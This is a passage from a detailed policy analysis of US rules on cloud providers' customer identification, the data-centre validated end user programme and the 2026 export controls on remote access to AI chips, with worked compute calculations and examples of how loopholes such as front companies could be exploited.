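and their combined peak is only about a hundredth of the required speed. Under the stopgap, the provider would not have had to report the front company's run even if it had known about the military client.

For larger runs, whether a provider must report depends largely on what it knows. The draft takes its definition of "knowledge" from export law, which includes both positive knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable. A court or regulator may infer such awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. A provider that rents 100,000 of the newest chips to a foreign AI company for four months could not plausibly claim ignorance, and forbidding its sales staff to ask questions would make its position worse. In one of the draft's examples, an American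 firm invests in a foreign company partly by giving it computing credits. The firm must report if it has reason to believe that the company will use the credits to train a covered model.

The standard penalizes providers for deliberately ignoring warning signs, but it does not require them to inspect workloads that look ordinary. The bureau asked which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a covered model. It would have had to settle this before the duty could mean the same thing at every provider.

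The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the precautions against theft of the finished model. It would have no field for the model's purpose or eventual recipient. The department could ask follow-up questions about national security risks, which might well cover purpose, but the provider would have to pass them on to its customer. The word "potential" in the definition also lets the department act on what a model could do without finding out how anyone intends to use it.

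The phrase "on behalf of" might have extended the rule to the front company if its training run had been large enough and the provider had learned of the foreign client. But another clause exempts accounts opened for use by verified American customers from the entire rule, and the draft does not specify which clause prevails.

### How the proposal differs from a security certification

A FedRAMP Certification and a customer identification program both produce written procedures and yearly paperwork, but they have almost no subject matter in common.

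| | FedRAMP Certification | The 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The provider's protection of federal data | Foreign customers and their beneficial owners |
| Timing | Before certification, then yearly for most classes, with frequent automated checks in between | Before the account opens, then periodically |
| Examiner | An independent assessor whom the provider hires, with the final decision usually FedRAMP's or an agency's | The provider or its reseller; the department may assess the program |
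| Evidence | Technical tests, logs, machine settings, code | Names, ownership, payment details, login addresses, identity documents |
| Who sees the result | Agencies see the evidence; the public can look up the certificate | The provider keeps the files; the department gets an annual summary |

The proposal would have covered customer identity, which FedRAMP does not, but with weaker proof. A FedRAMP assessor has to test whether a protective measure works. Under the proposal, the provider would attest to its own identity checks, and the draft does not require routine testing of that attestation. A tester could, for example, apply for an account with an invented company's papers and see whether the provider opens it.

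The results would also be of little use to outsiders. A health agency choosing a cloud provider can look up its certificate, but the proposal would not have given a chip manufacturer any similar way to check whether a provider knows its customers. Police and regulators would have benefited most, because they could have used a warrant to get a customer's name, owner, payment trail and login history, which the provider would already have had on file. One of the draft's stated purposes is to make such requests easier.

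### Where the rule stands

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had issued in 2021. In March 2026, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the cyber emergency and still listed the 2021 order among the measures taken under it.

The draft has therefore lost only part of its legal basis. The department could still use the 2021 order to adopt the identification duties and the special measures, neither of which concerns workloads. The duty to report training runs came from the revoked order, as did the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers, though the 2021 order does mention "sub-lessees". The president could restore the missing authority with a new order.

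There is little sign that the Department of Commerce intends to adopt the proposed rule. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year omits it from the three important actions listed for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which cover AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. Meanwhile, the government has put some customer checks into export law, and these depend on who supplies and receives advanced chips (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

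### Objections

Hackers who can break into a power company's network can also register a shell company, and some commenters in 2021 predicted that hackers would get around identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer (KYC) checks costly and ineffective at the scale of the cloud, and wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the proposal's aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but also expected the means to fail. The draft rule addresses the problem with a beneficial-owner requirement, which would expose a carelessly set up shell company but not one with a cooperative stand-in as its listed owner.

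Still, a check that some customers can evade can be useful if it makes evasion harder. Hackers go through servers quickly and would need a new, credible identity each time a provider closed an account. The front company needs only one identity for one contract, and can spend six months and a lawyer's fee on it. Uniform checks would thus hinder small, frequent abuse more than a single large training run. But orders for 1,000 GPUs are rare enough that a provider could spend days investigating each one, which it could never do for millions of small accounts. That is a good argument for a compute threshold like Egan and Heim's, but the identification part of the draft has none.

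Industry's complaint about cost is harder to assess, because the department's estimate runs from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The lower figure assumes about 25 affected providers. The upper one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which, the Bureau of Industry and Security concedes, probably do not resell cloud services. The bureau answered the complaint by noting that the draft lets providers design their own checks and lets resellers borrow a program. Both totals assume that an employee takes 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and record the result. That is enough time to compare a passport with a form but not to find a hidden client, so checks that might catch the front company would cost more per customer than the estimate assumes.

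Commenters wanted data collection to comply with European and Californian data-protection law. The bureau answered that the information was either unprotected or exempt, though European courts would decide for themselves what European law exempts. The draft limits access to staff who need the information and calls for encryption or other safeguards. These safeguards seem adequate for names and addresses, which providers mostly collect already. The log of every administrative login is more intrusive, since over two years it could show where a customer's engineers travelled and when they worked. But the draft does not require providers to inspect a customer's code or data.

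Some commenters feared that foreign customers would leave for foreign clouds, especially if the government used special measures. The draft would make the Secretary weigh competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but does not require this for the identification duties. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported customer identification as an important step despite its limits, but advised the bureau to delay the AI provisions until allies had adopted complementary ones. Egan and Heim also included international alignment in their scheme.

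The strongest objection to the proposal as drafted is probably that customers could avoid the checks by renting from a provider it didn't cover, because its duties apply to the provider rather than the chip. A Malaysian company renting out the same Nvidia processors from its own building in Malaysia would have had no duties, so the customers with the most to hide would have had a reason to go there. Training a large model is also easier to move than a bank account or a web shop with users nearby, since the developer cares little which country the machines are in.

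Finally, i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, argued that the department's definition of a provider ignores how much access companies actually have to customer information. The objection is fair for a company at the top of a chain of resellers, and providers also have limited access to information about workloads.

The "knowledge" standard answers part of this, as it covers only what a provider knows or deliberately avoids knowing. A provider can calculate an upper limit on training compute from its own invoice, so it can recognise nearly every run big enough to matter, provided the customer does not split the job among several providers or account names. But it cannot tell from an invoice whether the chips are training a model, let alone whether the model will be good at cyberattacks. Providers could comply with a reporting rule based on size alone, but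 the department would receive reports on both translation systems and weapons-related models and would have to tell them apart itself.

### Banks as the precedent

The law firm Freshfields, in *Does the IaaS order represent the emergence of anti cloud laundering law*, observes that the rules planned under the 2021 order are essentially anti-money-laundering rules with cloud providers in place of banks. The wording is similar too. American banks must also form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, and the 25 per cent ownership test comes from banking. Banks have had such duties for more than two decades, so their record is the best available evidence of how the cloud rules might work.

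The draft did not require independent testing, a safeguard that banks have. US law requires a bank's anti-money-laundering programme to include it, along with internal controls, a responsible officer and staff training. The tester may be the bank's own audit department or an outside firm, but may not help to run the programme. Tests usually take place every 12 to 18 months. The tester typically checks a sample of accounts to see whether staff verified the customers properly, then follows a sample of past transactions through the system. This shows whether the monitoring software raised alerts when it should have, whether employees investigated them, and whether the bank reported suspicious transactions to the authorities. The findings go to the board of directors or one of its committees, and government examiners can read them.

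TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, had all of this. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, to failing to file accurate reports of large cash transactions, and to money laundering. It agreed to pay roughly $3 billion, including about $1.8 billion to the Justice Department and $1.3 billion to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, with some of the payments credited against each other.

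According to the Justice Department, the bank left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them moved more than $470 million, largely by depositing cash in accounts in other people's names, and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its transactions. When staff filed the required reports on large cash deposits, they failed to name the man actually making them. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers withdraw money in Colombia by issuing dozens of cash cards.

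The Justice Department found that the bank's internal auditors and its federal regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about transaction monitoring, but management kept the budget flat and left the monitoring system essentially unchanged from 2014 to 2022. An auditor can report that a control is inadequate, but somebody with authority has to spend the money to fix it.

The TD Bank case weakens the hope that a compulsory audit would have made the 2024 proposal's identity checks dependable. TD Bank had such audits, and its regulators had far more staff and experience in this work than the Commerce Department has for clouds, yet the gap stayed open for most of a decade. One extreme case doesn't show that customer checks are useless, however. TD Bank's records also helped investigators reconstruct the schemes afterwards, which is how cloud providers' records were meant to be used under the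 proposal.

It also suggests how important it is to monitor customers after they open an account. The launderers' accounts had names attached, but the evidence of laundering was the cash, which the bank could count and trace between accounts. The 2024 draft would have required a provider to describe its tools for detecting large training runs, but it set no minimum standard for them. Even a conscientious provider would have less evidence than a bank teller. An employee at TD Bank could see one man paying bags of cash into other people's accounts, while the front company's account manager would see a customer that uses the 1,000 GPUs it ordered and pays its bill on time.

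## The Data Center Validated End User programme, which joined a security audit to limits on use

Export law can reach a Malaysian company that rents out Nvidia chips from its own building, when the chips need US permission to get there. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would not have covered such a company. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included the Data Center Validated End User programme, which relied on this need for permission. A foreign data centre could apply for advance approval to import AI chips, and in return its operator would accept a yearly security audit and limits on what anyone could do with the machines.

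BIS called an approved operator a validated end user (VEU). The "end user" here is the company running the data centre, not the customers who use its computing power. A general VEU programme already existed for companies in China and India, and a rule in the Federal Register (2024) extended it to data centres in other countries. Exporters would no longer need a separate licence for each sale to an approved operator. In its announcement, BIS said that setting strict requirements at the start would mean less paperwork for the industry afterwards.

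### The first version, October 2024

An applicant had to describe its guards, network, staff vetting and plans for handling incidents. It also had to list its current and potential customers unless a law prevented this, disclose any dealings with organisations on US sanctions lists, and state how much computing power each end use required. The government of the host country had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use.

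A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce then decided whether to approve an operator. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee needed a unanimous vote to approve an operator but only a majority to remove one from the list. It could also attach conditions to an approval. The Federal Register's examples include requiring the operator to admit US inspectors or to refuse to supply computing power above a set threshold to countries of concern.

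Approved operators would report twice a year. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required each report to contain an inventory of the chips, their arrival dates, a description of how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of customers "with a description of their utilization".

No FedRAMP report contains anything like that last item. BIS would have received a name and a description for the drug company, the retailer and the front company. The front company's description might have read "training a language model", which is true. The rule did not require anyone to test the description against measurements from the machines, but BIS could at least have compared the company's name with what US intelligence agencies knew.

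### Universal and national operators

In January 2025, BIS rebuilt the programme as part of a larger regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces most of the text. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, had easy access. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo had almost none. Most of the remaining countries could each receive 790 million TPP of chips between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips for validated data centres did not count towards that quota, which made validated status much more valuable.

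The rule created two kinds of status:

| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners | Companies based anywhere except the embargoed countries |
| Where it applied | Data centres anywhere except the embargoed countries | One country per approval |
| Size limit | At most 25 per cent of the company's AI computing power outside the 19 favoured countries, and 7 per cent in any one country there; US companies had to keep at least half at home | From 633 million TPP per country in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s |
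| Customer list in the twice-yearly report | No | Yes |

National applicants also had to explain how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. The rule suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. These measurements give evidence of where the chips are, whatever workload a customer runs on them.

BIS tried to deal with the chain of companies behind a rented chip. According to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the owner of the chips had to apply, and a separate operator needed its own approval. Neither requirement extended to resellers further down the chain, which the operator itself would have had to investigate.

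The January rule added detailed limits on use to the programme's guidelines, but it also shortened the operators' reports. Operators no longer had to describe how they or their customers used the computing power, so the programme lost its only routine report on workloads. Universal operators no longer had to list their customers at all. BIS may have considered the large American clouds trustworthy enough, or may have had no use for lists with hundreds of thousands of names.

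### The limits on use

Those guidelines are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, and paragraph 7 restricts the training of the most powerful models. An operator needs permission to train a model covered by entry 4E091 of the US control list outside the 19 favoured countries, or to provide infrastructure for such training to a company based outside them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular task, is allowed if it takes no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. Customers may also run finished models, so an operator would need some way to tell training from ordinary use.

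The law firm Perkins Coie explains that entry 4E091 covers the weights (parameters) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the models are "closed", meaning that their developers do not publish the weights. BIS based the threshold on training compute because it considered this a reasonable proxy for ability.

The threshold could also rise. A note in AGORA's copy of the rule exempts any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks. If somebody published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered. This kept the rule from restricting what anybody could download, but it meant an operator could not tell from the operation count alone whether a customer's model was covered. Developers could ask BIS for a ruling.

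Paragraph 9 makes the operator "responsible for ensuring" that nobody uses the chips to support military or intelligence bodies in the embargoed countries, weapons work and other activities that export law already restricts, or human rights abuses such as censorship, unlawful surveillance and the abusive collection of genetic data. The rule applies to training runs of any size. The front company's run of about 9 × 10²³ operations is far too small for paragraph 7 to apply, but if its client were the Chinese military, the operator would be in breach of paragraph 9 from the first day. Paragraph 9 makes no exception for an operator that did not know, whereas the 2024 proposal tied the duty to report a training run to the provider's knowledge. Both paragraphs would have allowed the Chinese retailer's recommender.

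To enforce these limits, paragraph 10 of the supplement requires the operator to give BIS a count of its chips every February and August, including any it has lost, moved or resold. Paragraph 11 requires it to monitor its own compliance, investigate its customers, tell BIS if it has failed to meet a requirement, and keep the records for five years. BIS may audit the records and the buildings, and may revoke the operator's status.

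### What the assessor would have signed

Only paragraph 14 involves an outside assessor. The data centre had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High (now Class D), plus nine further controls from the NIST catalogue on which FedRAMP High is based. Every year, a FedRAMP-recognised assessor that had already taken a cloud provider through certification at that level had to attest that the data centre met these requirements.

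The nine additions mostly covered physical security and staff, including test break-ins, continuous guards, a security operations centre and rules for contractors' employees. One addition, CM-7(4), comes closest to limiting use. It requires an organisation to list software that may not run on its system and to block that software. But the organisation chooses which software to list, and tenants normally install their own software on rented machines.

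According to BIS, the assessor attests to compliance with "the above NIST 800-53 requirements", meaning the catalogue controls, which do not include paragraphs 7 and 9. An assessor could therefore have signed an accurate attestation for a data centre where a tenant was training a forbidden model. A reader who saw FedRAMP High, an accredited assessor and a ban on military use in one document might easily have assumed that the assessor had also checked compliance with the ban.

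Dividing the work this way made sense because FedRAMP assessors are specialists in networks, access rights and locks, and tracing a shell company's military contracts takes different skills. The operator deals with the tenant every day and would lose its supply of chips if BIS revoked its status. For a company planning to install 40,000 GPUs, that loss is a much greater threat than the proposed $250,000 fine for poor identity checks.

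The same threat weakens paragraph 11, because an operator that discovers a forbidden training run has to report its own failure to the agency that can revoke its approval. A careful company might report anyway, since BIS could find the records later and punish it for not reporting, too. A less careful one would have a reason not to measure its tenants' workloads closely, and the yearly attestation would not reveal this.

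### Could the usage logs have closed the gap?

Paragraph 15 required operators to "generate logs and other records of usage", including records of how people used fine-tuning tools and third-party interfaces to AI models. Together with the five-year retention period in paragraph 11, this requirement could have given a later investigator the evidence they needed.

How useful the logs were would have depended on the service. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a finished product: the customer uploads data, and the provider runs the job. The provider then knows the size of the model and the amount of data, and can estimate the operations with a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, this gives

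6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

With that figure in the log, an operator could apply the 25 per cent test if it also knew how much compute was used for the original model.

A customer who rents whole machines leaves only the usual billing records and machine measurements, because the numbers of parameters and tokens stay inside its own software. Paragraph 15 did not specify which of these to record or require anyone to compare the logs with the limits in paragraph 7. Paragraph 15 is headed "AI-Specific Cybersecurity" and cites cybersecurity agencies' guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers.

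The supplement is far more exact about the theft of model weights. Operators had to work out how fast data needed to leave through every interface that gave access to a controlled model's weights, and cap the flow at that rate. If the rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface was permitted. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. An engineer can test such a limit. BIS could have written a comparable rule for paragraph 7, for example by requiring an operations estimate for every job above a certain number of chip-hours and having the assessor recalculate a sample. That would have made compliance with the compute limit much easier to check, though not compliance with the ban on military uses.

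### A fine-tuning run in Malaysia

Suppose a Dutch cloud company has universal status and a data centre in Malaysia. A Japanese developer has trained a closed model at home with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and no published model is as capable. The developer rents 20,000 H100s at the Malaysian site for fine-tuning. It may store the weights there, because the operator is based in a favoured country and the site meets the security rules. Malaysia itself is not a favoured country, so the 25 per cent limit applies. (Paragraph 7 addresses the operator, but it would achieve little if tenants could do what the operator may not, so the example assumes that it covers them too.)

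The limit is 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At the 34 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the cluster reaches it after

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.34) ≈ 7.4 million seconds, or 86 days

The developer carries on for 103 days and uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 per cent of the original. Each party would have different evidence of this:

| Party | Record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese developer | Its own training logs for both runs | The full breach |
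| Dutch operator | Invoice | 20,000 GPUs for 103 days, so at most 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Dutch operator | Chip measurements, if it collects them | Roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Independent assessor | Evidence for the security controls | That access controls, monitoring and guards work |
| BIS | Twice-yearly chip count | At least 20,000 H100s in Malaysia |

The invoice alone cannot show whether the fine-tuning was lawful. If the chips had run at less than about 28 per cent of their peak, the same 103 days would have been lawful. Good measurements of chip activity would let the operator estimate the fine-tuning compute more closely, but it would still not know how much compute the original training used. That training took place in Japan, on machines that the Dutch company never saw, and developers of closed models often keep the amount of compute secret. If the developer claimed to have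 used 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations for the original training, the fine-tuning would come to 24 per cent of that and appear legal.

The developer could also split the job into two runs of 15 per cent each, perhaps with different operators. Paragraph 7 does not specify whether successive runs count together, and neither operator would see the other's share.

A conscientious operator would have asked the developer for its original training records before renting out the machines, and paragraph 11 gave it a good reason to ask. BIS could have demanded whatever the operator had on file. If the operator had never asked, BIS would have found invoices and perhaps measurements, and would have had to get the rest from a Japanese company that was not a validated end user. None of these records would have shown who was going to use the fine-tuned model.

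### No announced approvals

BIS does not appear to have announced the approval of any data centre. The regulation provided for a public list naming approved operators, but an operator could use its approval letter before it was listed, so an unpublished approval is conceivable. The government did prepare for shipments. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES* created separate codes, C76 and C77, for export filings that relied on universal or national status, but the existence of these codes does not show that anyone used them.

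The programme had little time to produce results. Companies were due to start complying with most of the January 2025 rule on 15 May 2025. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS announced on 12 May that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, which allied governments and the American AI industry had criticised. The audit requirement in paragraph 14 was not due to be met until January 2026, eight months after that announcement.

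The text remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the new rule on remote access to chips removed it. According to the National Law Review (2026), that rule abolished the data-centre programme and the control on model weights but kept the general VEU programme. The Vanguard USA quotes the rule's statement that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The programme is therefore evidence of how regulators thought an audit and limits on use could be combined, but not of how well operators would have monitored their tenants.

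### Private assurances in the Gulf

The large chip exports to the Gulf went ahead under individual licences and promises from the companies involved. The most important of these is G42, an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi. American politicians had worried about its links with China, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The two companies also signed what they called a binding assurance agreement, worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

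The agreement covers security, compliance with export law, responsible use of AI and checks on customers. It differs from Supplement No. 10 in who enforces it. G42 owes its obligations to Microsoft, which can take a dispute to arbitration in London. Microsoft has the technical knowledge to notice problems and can withhold its technology. But it is also G42's investor, supplier and business partner, so it has much to lose from finding a serious breach. The US government can exert pressure mainly by refusing further licences.

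G42 says its compliance system for American chips, the "regulated technology environment", keeps the chips in controlled facilities, limits access to approved users and meets US reporting conditions. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The arrangement resembles the VEU programme in combining security measures, customer checks and reports to the government. However, the announcements about G42 do not include the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot check them for flaws such as the weakness in the 25 per cent test in paragraph 7 of the VEU supplement.

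In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in its data centres in the United Arab Emirates under earlier licences, and that licences granted that September allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. It also named the kinds of AI models that customers could use on these chips. The announcements from 2024 and 2025 did not include an assessor's findings, the number of customers turned away or the number of workloads investigated, so they confirm how much hardware the US government allowed into the country but not whether the promised customer checks worked.

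## The 2026 US export rules on remote access to AI chips

BIS never enforced its scheme for approving whole data centres in advance. In 2026 it instead added questions about customers to the licensing of chip sales. A January rule lets Chinese buyers apply for Nvidia's H200 chip, subject to conditions on who will use it. Another rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

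### A tested chip and an untested customer

The H200 does as many operations per second as the H100 but has more memory. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to sell such chips to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy them, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The change applies only to chips below 21,000 TPP, with memory bandwidth also below a set limit, that are exported from the United States to a buyer in China or Macau. The presumption of refusal stayed in place for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

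Some of the conditions protect American supply. The total processing power sold to China, for example, may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product. The rest concern the chip, the buyer and the people who will log in:

| What BIS wants to know | Who supplies the answer | Outside test that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip can do | Exporter | An American laboratory tests a sample of every shipment |
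| How the buyer screens its customers | Buyer, through the exporter | None |
| Which companies from eight listed countries will use the chips remotely | Buyer or another party that knows, through the exporter | None |
| That no military or weapons user will have access | Exporter | None |
| Where models trained on the chips will go | Buyer and its tenants, through the exporter | None |
| How the buyer guards the building | Exporter | None |

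The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and own no stake in any party to the sale. It chooses its own sample and confirms that figures such as processing performance and memory bandwidth do not exceed those in the application. It can do this before the chips leave the country, without asking the buyer anything. The announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* described the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance specifications for the laboratory to check.

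Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai imports 1,000 H200s and rents them to the front company from the earlier example. If the front company is Chinese, the exporter has to include it in a list of users given to BIS, which can compare the name with what American intelligence agencies know. If a stand-in registered the front company in Delaware and it has no Chinese parent, the exporter does not have to list it. In both cases the list would omit the military client, because the client never logs in.

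The condition on trained models is more ambitious. When the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its tenants will pass on the weights of models trained on those chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its tenants must also promise not to let military users reach such a model remotely. Neither FedRAMP nor the 2024 proposal covered who receives a tenant's model. But the front company would be promising not to do what it was set up to do. If BIS discovered a breach, it could investigate or refuse the next licence.

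BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of these certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It could interview tenants or ask for their contracts, but it has not promised to check any particular statement. Most of the evidence about the chips' users comes from the form that applicants fill in. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the extra form-filling would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application.

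### Renting chips outside China

As US controls tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to customers in China, who could then use the chips without importing them. BIS announced rules on this remote access on 16 November 2026, while US authorities were investigating one such data-centre company, Megaspeed.

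The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence when a supplier has "knowledge" that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a foreign data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for restricted companies. A restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application individually, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

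The word "for" makes the rule much broader than a ban on Chinese tenants. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. A Singaporean developer with no Chinese shareholders could therefore come under the rule.

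The threshold applies to the total that a data centre provides to all restricted companies, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed it. The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. An operator that runs 500 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka as a single pool cannot avoid a licence by dividing a Chinese customer's job between the two sites.

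A data centre may take on its first Chinese customer years after buying its chips. BIS treats this change of use as a new in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move, and the owner or operator then needs a licence. Suppliers who sell without a licence must tell recipients about this rule, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

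BIS also reads an older provision, section 744.23, as requiring a licence when a restricted company has remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests can give different results. A data centre that rents all of its 400 H100s to one Chinese company provides only 6.3 million TPP, but the company's share is 100 per cent. A data centre that rents 2,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese customers provides 31.7 million TPP, but this is only 20 per cent of its computing power.

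Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Nor does BIS define the "significant" computing power that triggers the duty, though it apparently means the 12 million threshold. An operator in Johor with a three-year Chinese contract therefore cannot be certain what it would be violating if it missed the deadline.

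The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these reports identify the parties and their parents, the product, the quantity and the destination, so they help trace chips but don't cover workloads. Under a separate arrangement, the Commerce Department approved the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies in July 2026 to receive AI chips without a licence.

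Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that the section regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in Virginia has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new control, while the same order in Japan would need a licence. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer, but the Commerce Department never adopted it. The gap matters less for investigations after the fact, because police can obtain a warrant more easily in Virginia than in Johor, but an American provider may never have collected the customer information they would want.

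### The seller has to ask

A chip seller normally knows the data centre it sells to but has no contact with the data centre's customers. Section 744.24 tries to change this through the export-law definition of knowledge, which the 2024 proposal also used. To show that it does not know of a forbidden use, a seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to produce it for BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt.

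Suppose a server maker is about to sell 5,000 H100s to a cloud company in Japan and asks to see the company's customer checks. If the company has never investigated who owns its tenants, it has nothing to send, and the server maker has to resolve the problem, get a licence or give up the sale. The 2024 proposal did not cover such a company, but the November rule gives its supplier a strong reason to withhold the chips it needs until it has checked its customers.

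The presumption penalises buyers for withholding information, but it does less about misleading answers. If the Japanese company sends a file showing that a Delaware firm with an American owner has booked 1,000 of the GPUs, the seller has the information that BIS expects. The file is accurate as far as it goes, but the firm is the front company. If it works for a Chinese arms manufacturer, the rule requires a licence, even though the checks that BIS describes cover only ownership and control, like those in the 2024 proposal. To find the connection, the seller would have to ask the data centre what its tenants do and for whom.

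The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to find out about their customers' customers and how they use the computing capacity, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. A new contract could require every tenant with more than 500 GPUs to name the recipient of its model and produce the agreement on request. That would give an honest operator better evidence than any of the earlier schemes. But the operator profits from renting out the chips and the seller from selling them, and no independent assessor reviews the file before the chips ship.

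The seller's knowledge also matters only at the time of the transaction. Once the chips are in Japan, the operator is responsible for noticing any change in how they are used, and the seller's influence depends on whether the operator wants to buy more.

### What 12 million TPP allows

BIS set the threshold low. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s exceed it. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 in racks of 72, so four racks of B300s exceed the threshold. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the current threshold.

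Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the number of operations. At 16 bits, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At 40 per cent utilisation, slightly more than the 34 per cent assumed earlier, 90 days of training at that capacity comes to

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By the rule of thumb from the fine-tuning example, this is enough to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens. Chips do about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, while their TPP stays the same, so a customer who trained at 8 bits could get nearly 4.7 × 10²⁴ in the same period. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which BIS proposed in 2024 that American developers should file quarterly reports, would take

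10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

The limit therefore works well against someone who wants to train a frontier model in one unlicensed data centre. It is less useful against the front company, which ordered 1,000 H100s for 30 days. With 757 H100s, the company could do the same training in 40 days and stay below the threshold. As long as those chips made up less than half of the data centre's capacity, neither BIS test would cover the rental, even if everybody knew about the Chinese client. Older export rules on military use might still apply, but it is uncertain whether they cover rented computing power.

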